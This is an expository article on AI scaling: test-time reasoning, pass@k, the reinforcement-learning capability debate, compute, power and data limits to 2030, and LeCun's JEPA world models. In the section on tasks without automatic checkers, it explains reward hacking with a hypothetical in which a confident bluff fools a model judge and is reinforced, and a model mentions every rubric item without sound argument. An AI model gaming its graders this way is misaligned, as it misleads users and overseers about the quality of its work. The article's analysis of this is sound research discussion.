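A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more computation. Each step it writes also becomes part of its input, so it can keep partial results, detect a contradiction and start again. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that an agent working from the original bug report fixed one bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomers, 47% of the time at low reasoning effort and 99% of the time at high effort. Its success rate averaged 99.6% across ten descriptions of the same bug that were more structured than the original report. Some of the extra reasoning may therefore have gone into interpreting the original report.

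A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts, by the earlier formula 1 − (1 − p)^k with p = 1% and k = 300. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts, so a problem that the model solves once in ten thousand tries would need about 30,000.

But only about three of those 300 attempts are correct, and someone has to find them. A program that tests the code can do this immediately. Choosing the most frequent answer usually fails, because any common mistake will outnumber the three correct solutions. A user who can't recognise a correct solution and picks an attempt at random has the same 1% chance of success as with a single attempt.

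Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. It can distinguish models that score the same on a single attempt. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves the same 1% of problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 1%, but with 300 attempts the first reaches about 95% and the second stays at 1%.

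### New abilities, or more reliable old ones?

The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds is largely about pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and some tests allowed up to 1,024 attempts. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

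Training on correct answers can reduce the number of problems a model can solve, because it concentrates probability on the approaches that already work best. Suppose it raises the success rate on one problem from 10% to 80% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0.01%. The average score rises a lot, but the chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts falls from 92% to under 3%.

To check whether the base models were only guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 very hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also argue that the trained models' solutions were already likely under the base model, but that analysis used only two competition problems. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so almost any proof is "already in the base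 model" and would eventually appear with unlimited attempts. A more useful comparison is what models can find within an affordable budget.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports Yue and colleagues with a different kind of evidence. It concludes that the training changes which outputs a model produces but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors much the same.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that models learn to solve some new problems even as pass@k falls. The study trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems and tracked the test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some of these, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before. Most of the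 losses came late in training. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They could train on these problems because they scored each failure as −1 instead of comparing it with a group average. The model learns to avoid the wrong solutions it has tried, which makes untried ones more probable. Their full method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of three problems on a 30-problem mathematics competition. On another benchmark, OlympiadBench, it equaled the base model's score.

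Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that they did not train their models for long enough. Cai and colleagues cite evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. The best-known example is ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, which ran for roughly 2,000 training steps, compared with 140 in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The same recipe can therefore look unpromising or promising depending partly on when researchers stop training.

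Cai and colleagues got larger gains by adding a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, showed the model worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. But the new ideas came from the teacher, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that copying a stronger model's reasoning extends the range of problems a weaker model can solve. A company with the strongest model has no stronger one to copy, so it would have to rely on human experts or its own model's discoveries.

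A model might also create something new by combining skills it already has. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned individual functions such as f and g. Reinforcement learning then taught them to compute f(g(x)), which they had never seen. *Select and Improve* (2026), however, reports that models learned to solve chains of three to five parts if they had seen a few two-part problems, but did not improve at all if they had learned only the separate skills.

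Qu's own experiments help explain the difference. Three small language models could fail to improve even when they had mastered every component, because they never produced a complete solution for the training to reward. A modest number of worked examples was enough for them to start improving. Once a model can combine skills, practice seems to help a great deal. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

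Greater reliability can also bring new problems within reach, so reliability and new ability are less separate than the dispute implies. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) stresses that errors compound along a chain of reasoning. If a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it will succeed about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 95%, without teaching the model any new kind of step, it will succeed about once in 13.

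This sharpening won't help if the solution needs a kind of step that the model never takes. *OMEGA* (2025) tested this with mathematics problems that required a new strategy. Reinforcement learning improved performance on familiar problem types, but accuracy on the new ones stayed near zero in most settings. On one type, where the base model had done unusually well, training reduced accuracy.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the current consensus as a compromise in which reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities. This fits most of these results and makes pretraining more important, because pretraining largely determines that limit. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in controlled experiments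 that adding a stage of targeted training between pretraining and reinforcement learning improved results on the hardest unfamiliar tasks by 10.8% within the same compute budget.

Most of this evidence comes from models that are far smaller than the companies' best and had far less training. Epoch AI says that scaling up reinforcement learning has let frontier models do tasks that no amount of extra answering time would have made possible before. It offers this as an observation, without a before-and-after experiment like Yue and colleagues'. Experiments on small models can't settle the separate question of whether current models can go well beyond their training, for example by proving open conjectures.

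### Why more training gets expensive

Toby Ord has made the best-known case that this kind of training will soon cost too much to scale, partly because it gives the model so little information. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write a million tokens and then learn only whether it passed. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, when success and failure are equally likely, and only 0.08 bits when the model succeeds 1% of the time. Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning on long frontier tasks yields about a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

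That explains why the training is expensive, but not why its returns should diminish faster. If every unit of reinforcement learning were a million times less informative, the curve of progress against compute would shift on a logarithmic chart but would not get flatter. It would flatten if each unit yielded less and less information as training went on, which could happen if models need ever longer attempts to solve ever harder problems.

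Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates how quickly scores rise with compute, using charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning models. The charts' horizontal axes are logarithmic, so a straight line means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying the compute again. By Ord's reading, giving the model o1 a hundred times more compute to answer with raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more training compute.

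Companies could afford such increases because reinforcement learning initially used very little compute. When it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds about 9% to the total training bill. When the two use equal amounts, the same increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that xAI had reached that point and that its rivals were close. He estimated that matching the jump from one numbered GPT generation to the next through reinforcement learning alone would require a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

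Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord estimated slopes from a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the numbers, and that better methods can change the slope. His estimate is very sensitive to the slope. If it doubled, half as many tenfold increases would be needed, so a millionfold increase would become a thousandfold one. Even that would multiply total training spending by about 500 for a company already spending equally on both stages. Ord's objection to brute-force scaling therefore holds even if his numbers are far off, but it doesn't apply to gains from better methods.

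The most careful public measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their experiments used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time. They found that success on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the success rate after training with compute C.
- R₀ is the success rate at the start.
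- A is the ceiling, the rate that the model approaches however long training continues.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

With B = 1, a model achieves 50% of its possible gain at C_mid, 91% at ten times that compute and 99% at a hundred times. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and closely predicted the second half, so a company can tell fairly early when a run is approaching its ceiling.

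The ceiling depends on the model, the training recipe and the set of problems. A larger model had a higher ceiling, and a small technical fix, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, raised it from 52% to 61%. A flattening curve is therefore good evidence that a particular run is near its limit, but it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning as a whole is. Khatri and colleagues also found that methods that perform best at small scale can fall behind at large scale, so finding the next improvement takes expensive experiments.

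Ord concluded that AI companies may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, but he assumed that pretraining had stalled. OpenAI's 2026 loss figures contradict that assumption.

### What an answer costs

The company pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once. Ord estimates that OpenAI's first reasoning models produced chains of thought about 30 times longer than their base models did, and that this extra length, rather than the training itself, accounted for most of the gain in performance.

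These costs matter less if they fall quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (*The Price of Progress*, 2025) and Zhu (*The Price of Intelligence*, 2026) collected historical prices to see whether they do. Epoch AI compared two models on a set of hard mathematics problems.

| Source | What it measured | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Lowest cost of reaching a given test score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times cheaper per year |
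| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running the frontier models | Same | 3 to 18 times dearer per year |
| Epoch AI | Cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath | April to December 2025 | About 3 times cheaper in eight months |
| Zhu | List price per token for a given capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 40% cheaper per year |
| Zhu | Price per completed task for a given capability | Months with usable data | No decline established |

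The first two rows can both be true because last year's best performance quickly gets cheaper to match, even though this year's best costs more than last year's did at the time. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was only about half as fast when they held spending constant.

Zhu's per-token figure is lower partly because it covers the whole market, whereas Gundlach and colleagues followed the cheapest model at each level. All of the fall came from better models entering at similar prices, and there was no fall between January and July 2026. Zhu's per-task result is much weaker evidence. Zhu had token counts from only one moment in summer 2026 and had to apply them to earlier months. Emberson and Roodman's rival estimate, that the cost of completing tasks falls thirteenfold a year, is based on 87 models, and Zhu's data cover only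 14 of them. Zhu's data therefore neither confirm nor refute the per-task decline.

Zhu and Epoch AI warn that test scores may exaggerate the savings. Small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks but fail more easily on other tasks. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of leaking into training data, the estimated price decline was much slower under two of the three statistical methods.

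The cost of AI also has to be compared with the cost of human work. In spring 2026, Todd estimated that an hour-long coding task cost about $0.30 for an AI agent and $30 for a person. At those prices, a company could let an agent reason ten times longer and still save 90%. But 300 attempts would cost $90, three times the human price, before the cost of checking the results. High running costs are thus a bigger obstacle to using AI widely than to building the first system that can do a job. They would also lengthen AGI timelines if automated research needs huge numbers of agents reasoning at length.

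### Tasks that no program can check

The reinforcement learning experiments described so far used mathematics, code or puzzles with known answers. For work without an answer key, developers have two main substitutes. One is a model judge, a second language model that scores each attempt. The other is a rubric, a list of specific criteria that an expert writes for a task and a judge applies one by one. A rubric for a legal memo might require it to name the governing statute, address the main counter-argument and state the deadline for an appeal.

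A judge that is usually right can still be poor at picking out rare good answers. In the earlier case of 300 attempts with three good ones, a judge that accepts 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones will accept about three good answers and fifteen bad ones, so roughly five out of six accepted answers will be bad.

Random mistakes of this kind do less damage in training, because good answers still score higher on average and the errors partly cancel out. Systematic mistakes do much more. Suppose one attempt in 200 contains a confident bluff that always fools the judge, and that bluffs score 1.0 on average while good answers score 0.9. Training will gradually make bluffing more common, even though good answers were twice as common at the start. Researchers call this reward hacking. Rubrics make it harder by replacing one vague judgement with several narrow ones, but a model can still learn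 to mention every rubric item without making a sound argument.

Even exact checkers reward things that nobody intended. Chen and colleagues found that some apparent mathematical errors were failures to put the answer where the checking program looked for it. They therefore attribute part of the early gain from reinforcement learning to better formatting and instruction-following. A researcher can discover this in mathematics by comparing the answers with the key, but for a legal strategy, the only check on the grader's verdict may be another expert's opinion.

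Another approach is to train on smaller skills that a program can check and hope that the model will combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) notes that rewards and checkers may be easier to design for smaller tasks. But the results of Qu and of *Select and Improve* suggest that this may not work, because their models could master all the component skills without learning the full task. A model trained to find relevant cases, check citations and calculate damages might still be bad at deciding whether a client should settle.

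Epoch AI says much of the effort since OpenAI's early reasoning models has gone into extending reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and coding. The companies' timelines depend on that effort succeeding for work whose value takes a long time to judge. Someone training a model to choose research directions might wait months for each result, and then have to work out whether a failed project was a bad idea or a good one carried out badly.

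## Can compute, data and power grow as fast as the timelines assume?

Training compute can probably keep growing until 2030, but not at the fivefold yearly rate of recent years. A slowdown would have little effect on OpenAI's goal for March 2028, but a much larger effect on timelines that end around 2030. A very large data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the sites that could serve the 2028 goal were under construction by 2026.

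Most AGI timelines extend a trend that growing inputs have driven, so their dates depend on that growth continuing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes "compute-centric" models that do this explicitly, projecting trends in processing power, hardware investment and training compute to estimate when AGI will arrive. If these inputs grow more slowly than projected, the forecasts move later even if every scaling law holds.

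### What fivefold growth would require

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020. For notable AI models of all kinds, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1 times a year since 2010, mostly from larger clusters of chips. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was that of xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Five more years at the same rate would give

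5 × 10^26 × 5^5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^30 operations in 2030.

Epoch's uncertainty range of four to six times a year would put the result anywhere between 5 × 10^29 and 4 × 10^30.

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by the end of the decade. That is an eighth of the extrapolated figure and requires growth of only 3.3 times a year from Grok 4. Epoch AI's 2025 update, *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects about 10^29, or growth of 2.9 times a year from Grok 4. Even at the slower rate, the largest model would exceed GPT-4 in scale by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2.

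Nobody outside the companies can say whether the fivefold trend still holds. As of October 2026, no public estimate of training compute was known for any closed model released that year, and Epoch AI's latest publications up to early December list none. In May, Epoch said in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it had limited data on closed models since early 2025.

Epoch's 2024 study estimated the largest run that each physical limit would allow by 2030:

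| Limit | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency limits the size of a training run because the chips must finish one update of the weights before they start the next, and each update takes a minimum time. Processing more tokens per update helps only up to a point. The latency limit is above the extrapolated 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP. The power limit is much tighter, since one campus could not power a run of that size and it would be close to the most that linked sites could support.

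### Electricity

Epoch's power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected three changes to cut the power needed by a factor of 24 by 2030: a factor of four from more efficient chips, two from less precise arithmetic, and three from longer runs. The larger run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. The same calculation for 1.6 × 10^30 operations gives 45 gigawatts, nearly a tenth of average US electricity generation in 2023.

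The power saving from longer runs now looks doubtful. According to Epoch's 2025 report, frontier runs seem to have settled at around two months, about as long as Llama's, partly because chips and methods improve during a long run. Without that saving, the two runs would need 17 and 135 gigawatts.

Training compute would also grow more slowly if runs stopped getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer runs. Without that contribution, and with clusters growing no faster than before, training compute would grow about threefold a year, close to the rate needed for the run Epoch considers feasible.

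OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that training uses roughly a third of AI power, and experiments and serving customers use the rest. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts, about 4 would be available for training, so a 6-gigawatt run by 2030 looks attainable. On the same split, a 45-gigawatt run would require a company with 135 gigawatts in total, more than a quarter of average US generation.

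Delivering enough power to a single site is a separate problem. In 2024 the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that sites for 1-gigawatt data centres existed but one for 5 gigawatts would be hard to find. At the time, Northern Virginia's nearly 300 data centres shared about 5 gigawatts. A company can avoid the grid by buying directly from a power station, but when Amazon tried to buy 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant, two utilities objected that the deal avoided shared grid costs. The most recent US power stations above 3 gigawatts took about five years to build, although Epoch thought gas or solar plants could add a lot of power within three to five years of a decision to build them.

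By November 2026 the largest AI sites were approaching 1 gigawatt each. Companies can train one model across several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5, so a single site's grid connection does not strictly limit the size of a training run. But splitting the work across sites does not reduce the total power needed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts in July 2026, comparable to New York state's power use.

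### Chips and memory

Chip supply is growing only half as fast as training compute has. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Training runs could grow faster than chip supply because each used only about 2.5% of the world's installed chip capacity, by Epoch's 2025 estimate.

That room would run out quickly if training compute grew fivefold a year and installed capacity grew 2.5-fold. One run's share of capacity would double every year, from 2.5% to 80% after five years. Longer runs and lower-precision arithmetic could cut that share several times over, but competitors would want chips too. If training compute grew 3.3-fold a year instead, the share would reach only 10% over the same period.

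Epoch's 2024 study found that the tightest constraints on making more chips were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Faster processors add little without more memory because they sit idle while they wait for data.

Memory matters even more when a model serves customers, because the chip has to keep reading the model's weights as the model writes. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, a measure that accounts for memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Demand seems to be growing faster still. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the growth in demand for tokens at about ten times a year, though it notes that supply and demand are hard to compare directly. The price of an hour on a graphics processor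 rose about 30% in early 2026, and in November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described chip demand as outstripping supply. A company that gives chips to a training run must therefore turn away more paying work than before.

### Human text and its substitutes

Larger runs also need more data. Hoffmann and colleagues' work on Chinchilla gives a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, a run with Grok 4's compute would use about 41 trillion tokens, and a run of 1.6 × 10^30 operations would use about 2.3 quadrillion. Epoch estimated in a 2024 study that the indexed web held 500 trillion words and would grow by half by 2030. In a 2025 report, it put the stock of public human text at 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion tokens and said developers could plausibly exhaust it before 2027.

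The calculation overstates the need for human text, because companies now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning, which uses little of it. To train its reasoning model R1 this way, the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems, and the model generated trillions of tokens while attempting them. Images, audio and video might also enlarge the stock of training data tenfold or more. But models handle images less well than text, and nobody has established that a token of video improves a model as much as a token of text.

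Companies can also train on synthetic data, which is text written by models. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were already producing around 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year, nearly as much as the 41 trillion for Grok 4. Its quality is the problem. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 documents for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, and a successor trained only on those documents will never learn it. Over several generations, rare knowledge disappears while common mistakes remain. This is called model collapse.

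Mixing in human text and checking the model's output both reduce this loss. A program that keeps only correct solutions adds information the model did not have, namely which of its attempts were right. Like reinforcement learning, this works well in mathematics and code but less well elsewhere. Epoch's report acknowledges that important abilities may lie outside what a model can generate for itself. Data is therefore unlikely to stop training runs from growing before 2030, but the added data may improve models much more in some fields than in others.

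### The wait between building and training

Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis, is the largest known AI data centre, with computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. If xAI used all of it for one two-month run, at 30% of the chips' peak 8-bit speed, it could carry out about 5 × 10^27 operations. Keeping up with the fivefold trend would take 2.5 × 10^27 operations in 2026 and 1.25 × 10^28 in 2027, so the site is large enough for 2026 but not for 2027.

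In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at its Hyperion site by January 2028. A two-month training run there could use about 1.1 × 10^28 operations, less than a fifth of the 6 × 10^28 that the trend implies for 2028. To keep up with the trend, Meta would have to train for most of a year or link Hyperion with several sites of the same size.

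Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, after which the company still has to pretrain the model, improve it with reinforcement learning and test it. Epoch's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that this wait will get longer as compute grows. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, while building a cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years. Investors also want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from 2030 to around 2035.

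That estimate is rough. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, and a company can apply for permits before it has all the money. Spending had also not slowed by November 2026, when Epoch found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch's lead-time forecast had assumed that OpenAI's would grow 2.2-fold a year.

### Can better algorithms replace hardware?

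The pace of progress depends on improvements in training methods as well as hardware. Genewein and colleagues assume a threefold gain a year from better training methods, but they also cite a newer estimate by Ho and colleagues of about sixfold. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take under each estimate.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Algorithms improve 3× a year | Algorithms improve 6× a year |
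|---|---|---|
| 5× (trend since 2020) | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 3.3× (Epoch's feasible run) | 3.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.5× (flat spending, better chips) | 4.6 years | 3.1 years |

If growth slows from fivefold to 3.3-fold, the timelines lengthen by only a few months. Flat spending adds one to two years, and uncertainty about algorithms matters almost as much.

But algorithmic progress probably depends on hardware, though the table treats the two as independent. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips, and some methods show benefits only at large scale. If compute growth slowed sharply, algorithmic progress would probably slow too, unless AI systems made research more efficient.

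### Will growth slow after 2027?

In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", because a large batch of new compute was due to arrive first. He based this on his case against scaling up reinforcement learning and on his assumption that pretraining had stalled, which OpenAI's loss figures have since undermined. He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times more compute, and that the industry has done this once but would need another millionfold increase to do it again. That figure depends on which error he means, since a hundredfold increase is enough to halve the reducible loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

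*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* replies differently, arguing that effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy, because algorithms would improve threefold and hardware 1.4-fold each year. That answers anyone who expects progress to stop, but Ord claims only that growing compute will contribute less than it used to.

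Epoch's analysis from May 2026 gives a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, a 20% share will reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

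Sustaining fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch does not expect compute growth to stop suddenly, because even constant spending would keep adding chips for years and the chips would keep improving. But it considers fourfold growth feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. A forecast of AGI that needs fourfold growth into the 2030s therefore already assumes much of the economic success that AGI is supposed to bring.

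## Do language models need a separate model of the physical world?

Yann LeCun has argued for years that language models learn from the wrong material, in which case more compute will not help much. He wants AI to have a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. His case is weak for work done at a computer, where language models now complete long tasks that his argument about errors seemed to rule out. It is stronger in robotics, where neither language-based systems nor world models can yet handle ordinary objects reliably.

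### LeCun's case

LeCun invented the convolutional neural network and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left to found AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs with a reported $1 billion in seed funding. He thinks language models are useful, but before leaving Meta he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*).

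One of his reasons is that text carries too little information about the world. He argued in Paris in July 2026 that a child learns more from watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. A rough calculation makes this plausible. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so if the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, the child has received about 1.2 × 10^14 bytes. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule implies 41 trillion tokens for Grok 4, or about 1.6 × 10^14 bytes at four bytes each. By age four, a child has therefore taken in nearly as much raw data as a text that would take a person over 200,000 years to read.

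But bytes are a poor measure of knowledge. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, and LeCun's architecture is designed to discard most of the detail. Large amounts of sensory data have not given machines a child's abilities either. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which follows LeCun's design, was trained on over a million hours of video, more than 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, and still often fails to pick up a box. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, while a writer for the publication Transformer qualified for a Florida licence after 50 hours of supervised driving.

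LeCun's other two reasons concern how language models work. The models write one token at a time, so he expects their mistakes to accumulate. He also thinks planning requires predicting what each possible action would do, whereas a language model learns to predict what people would write. He has said that today's AI systems "are all forms of System 1", psychologists' term for fast, automatic thinking. Supporters of world models suspect that language models fail at long tasks because they don't understand cause and effect well enough.

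### Do errors compound?

In the paper in which they criticise the concept of AGI, LeCun and his co-authors claim that language models' errors "diverge exponentially with prediction length", according to The Decoder. The simplest version of the argument assumes that each token has the same probability e of being a fatal error, independently of all the others. The first token is then right with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)², and so on:

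P(no error in n tokens) = (1 − e)^n

If a model makes an average of one error per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of being error-free, and a 10,000-token answer has about a one in 22,000 chance.

The arithmetic is right, but the calculation wrongly treats every token as having the same, independent chance of error. Errors cluster because some problems are harder than others. Suppose half of all answers have an error rate of 0.0001 per token and the other half 0.0019. The average is still 0.001, but about 18% of 10,000-token answers contain no error, almost all of them from the half with the lower rate. A model can also make more errors when it builds on its own earlier mistake.

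The more important assumption is that no error can be undone. If a model catches and repairs a share r of its errors, the formula becomes

P(no unrepaired error in n tokens) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

When r is 99%, the chance of success at 10,000 tokens rises to 90%. Reasoning models repair some of their errors, and an agent that runs its code detects failures immediately.

Language models also now finish work that would be nearly impossible according to the simple formula. OpenAI's agents succeed at four-to-eight-hour research tasks 35% of the time. If each task takes 100,000 tokens, that success rate implies only one uncorrected error per 95,000 tokens, though people made some of the corrections. The formula is therefore a reasonable way to account for the remaining errors, but it gives no reason to think the error rate cannot keep falling.

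World models also accumulate errors. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, lists this as a limit of its model, which predicts several steps ahead by feeding its own predictions back in. To limit the errors, the system takes one action, observes the result and plans again, much as a language agent does.

### How a joint embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A video generator has to predict every pixel, including the position of each leaf on a tree, whereas a JEPA such as V-JEPA 2 predicts only an abstract description of the scene. That description can leave out the leaves and still include the path of a ball rolling past them.

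1. Encode. A program cuts a video clip into small blocks and hides some of them. A neural network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, or embeddings, that describe their content.
2. Predict. A second network, the predictor, estimates the embeddings of the hidden blocks from those of the visible ones. Training reduces the difference between its estimates and the embeddings that an encoder gives when it sees the whole clip.
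3. Prevent collapse. The encoder could make prediction trivially easy by giving every scene the same embedding. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by taking its targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which the training step cannot adjust directly.
4. Add actions. Engineers freeze the encoder and train a new predictor on robot recordings. Given the current embedding and a movement of the arm, it predicts the next embedding.
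5. Plan. The system encodes a photograph of the desired result, tries out many possible actions in the predictor, and picks those whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal:

a* = argmin over a of ‖P(a; z_now) − z_goal‖

Here z_now and z_goal are the embeddings of the present scene and the goal image, and P(a; z_now) is the predicted embedding after actions a. The robot carries out the first action, observes the scene again and repeats the search.

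Collapse can also be partial, with a model learning what is easy to predict but not what it needs for a task. In *H-JEPA*, a joint project of AMI Labs and universities including New York University, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained a related model on robot videos filmed in many rooms. The background was easier to predict than the robot, so the encoder represented the room but not the robot's arm, and the model scored zero on planning. It recovered when it was also trained to infer the action taken between two successive embeddings.

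### How well it controls robots

The second stage of V-JEPA 2's training used only 62 hours of robot video. Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The model moved the gripper to the right place in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up an object and put it elsewhere in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box. Octo, a robot model trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded at this last task in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box.

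These pick-and-place results depended on human help. The researchers supplied much of the plan by giving the robot three photographs, which showed the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in its final position. The system switched from one photograph to the next on a fixed schedule. The researchers had also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

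*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, a 2026 paper from Meta and several universities, shows how much the photographs had helped. Given only the final image, the same kind of planner never succeeded at pick-and-place. To move a cup, the gripper must first reach it, which can take the gripper further from its position in the goal image, and the planner rejects moves that seem to lead away from the goal. The paper addresses this by adding a second world model that predicts further ahead at each step and supplies intermediate targets. Success rose to 70% with the cup and 60% with the box, in 50 trials each.

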